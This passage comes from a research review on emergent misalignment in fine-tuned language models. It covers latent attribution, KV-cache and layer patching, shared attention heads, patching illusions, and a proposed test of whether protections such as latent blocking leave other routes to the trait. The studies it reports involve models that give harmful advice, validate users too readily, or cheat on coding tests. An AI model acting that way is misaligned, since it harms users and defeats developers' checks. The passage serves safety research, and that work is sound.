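Here a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the answer's loss. If the gradient along d is −0.2 and the activation's projection onto d is 3 above average, the latent's attribution is 0.6. They computed the difference in attribution between misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts, using 35 pairs, and selected the 100 latents with the largest difference.

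More of these latents than of the top 100 by activation change, the kind of ranking Wang and colleagues had used, could steer the model towards or away from misalignment. The strongest latent represented provocative, over-the-top language, and steering with it raised misalignment by 53% in a well-behaved model. The same latent also ranked first in a separate model that validated users' beliefs too readily, and steering with it raised that behaviour by 40%.

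The method needs only one model and some answers with and without the trait. It could therefore identify candidate latents that a protected model still uses after blocking. But adding up the attributions would not give a valid share of the trait, because latent directions overlap and the sum would count some effects twice.

### Patching by layer and token

Activation patching replaces some of one model's activations with those of the other at a chosen layer and token, then runs the rest of the model as usual. Copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce the trait. Copying in the other direction tests whether the fine-tuned model needs the replaced activations to show the trait.

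*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) ran both tests on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To write a new token, a model uses keys and values stored from earlier tokens, known as the KV cache. The paper swapped these caches between the base model and rank-32 fine-tunes.

Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The unmodified base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer so far. When fine-tuned models used the base model's cache instead, misalignment mostly disappeared across the models. Much of this trait therefore comes from how the fine-tuned model processes earlier tokens. Skills such as extracting records from text mostly depended on generating the answer with the fine-tuned weights, rather than on the cache.

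A few positions mattered far more than others, especially the system-prompt tokens, the formatting tokens that separate turns, and the last prompt token. These tokens are the same in every training example. An intervention that edited only answer tokens would still let the activations at these positions change. Loos and Eberle describe earlier work in which Zhao and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by keeping the keys and values at the formatting tokens close to those of the base model during training.

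Which token positions matter also depends on how widely a behaviour spreads. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports experiments on models trained to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests, in which activations were replaced with those of the base model, one layer at a time. Patching the middle layers had the largest effects. Behaviours confined to the training context depended more on the system prompt and the user's header, while broader ones depended more on the header that opens the assistant's turn. A patching test for a context-gated trait should therefore include the cue's tokens.

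Both kinds of interaction appear in the cache experiments. Models fully fine-tuned on misaligned data gave misaligned answers 5% to 8% of the time. The base model gave them at most 1% of the time when it used a fine-tuned model's prompt cache, and the fine-tuned models gave them at most 2% of the time when they used the base model's cache. This looks like an AND arrangement, although the rates are low enough that the scale effect described above could explain much of it.

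Training Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German gave the opposite pattern at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the standard one. With the fine-tuned model's cache, the base model gave most of its answers in German. With the base model's cache, the fine-tuned model still gave 64% of its answers in German, compared with 0% at the standard rate. The learning rate's effect on misalignment was less clear.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also hints at an AND arrangement, in which the trait needs both a rise in harmful features and a fall in protective ones. Restoring some of the latents that had become less active realigned misaligned models, but suppressing many of the same latents in the original model did little to misalign it. However, repairing a model by steering is weak evidence of what caused the trait.

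### Heads that write along a known direction

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, come closer to connecting behaviour with a targeted direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and computed a mean-difference direction for misalignment in each model. For each direction, they looked for the attention heads that moved the base model's activation furthest towards it at layer 23. Three heads were in the top five for all three models.

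Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's outputs reduced misalignment without lowering coherence. The last column below shows the fraction of the fine-tuned model's shift towards the direction that appeared when the five heads were copied into the base model, calculated by dividing the published averages.

| Training data | Misaligned before | After replacing five heads | After replacing random heads | Misalignment removed | Shift along the direction |
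|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% | 22% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% | 48% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% | 52% |

The medical heads accounted for the smallest shift along the direction and the smallest reduction in misalignment. This is consistent with the direction carrying much of the trait, but three models are too few to establish it. The behaviour tests also used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Because the replacement covered each head's whole output, some of the improvement may have come from components outside the direction.

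### How patching can mislead

A successful patch shows that the replaced activity affects the behaviour under that run's conditions, but not that the trait originated at the patched location. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes the places where information takes effect from the weights that produce it. For example, layer 20 may carry a trait that fine-tuning created by changing the weights in layer 8.

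A failed patch is weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Another layer or token may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate through self-repair.

Patching a single direction can also activate a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose fine-tuning raises the first entry of an activation from 0 to 1, but no later layer uses that entry. The second entry is 0 in both models, but later layers would add twice its value to m. Replacing the original model's whole activation with the fine-tuned one doesn't change m. Patching only along (1, 1)/√2 adds (0.5, 0.5) to the activation, which raises m by 1. Patching in only the orthogonal remainder, (0.5, −0.5), would lower m by 1.

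*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It suggests checking for the illusion by removing the component of the direction that later layers don't read, then patching again. In the example, this leaves only the second entry, which is the same in both models, so the effect disappears.

Methods that train a direction to have a large effect are especially likely to overestimate its share of the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to change the sentiment of a film review. Patching along it just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire state. When they instead trained the direction to match the true effect, most of the excess disappeared. Persona vectors aren't optimised this way, but SAE latents chosen by steering tests are similarly selected for their effects, so their share could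 be overestimated too.

Patching may also create a hybrid activation that neither model would produce. Exchanging the whole cache usually left answers coherent, but in one language-parsing task it caused repetitive loops in 17% to 41% of answers. A developer can test for such damage by checking that answers stay coherent and by patching a random subspace of the same dimension with a change of the same size.

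### The missing measurement

No known published study has measured the targeted and untargeted shares in a model trained with preventative steering, ablation or latent blocking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu came closest when they patched a model whose misalignment had returned, but they replaced whole activations.

The experiment would add only two variants to the hybrid run described earlier, one restoring the rest of the activation and one restoring all of it. The table shows what a simple version of each explanation predicts.

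| Explanation | Targeted part restored | Rest restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention too weak | Trait disappears | Trait stays | Trait disappears |
| Another route at the same layer | Trait stays | Trait disappears | Trait disappears |
| Another route, with the targeted part pushing against the trait | Trait increases | Trait disappears | Trait disappears |
| Two routes, each sufficient | Trait stays | Trait stays | Trait disappears |
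| Later layers alone | Trait stays | Trait stays | Trait stays |

Real results would probably be mixtures of these. If the protection had worked fairly well, a researcher would also need many answers per run, roughly 2,300 independent ones for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misalignment from 2% to 1%. Log-odds on fixed continuations need far fewer samples, but they measure the model's preference between two given answers, so the researcher would still have to check that the model's own answers change in the same way.
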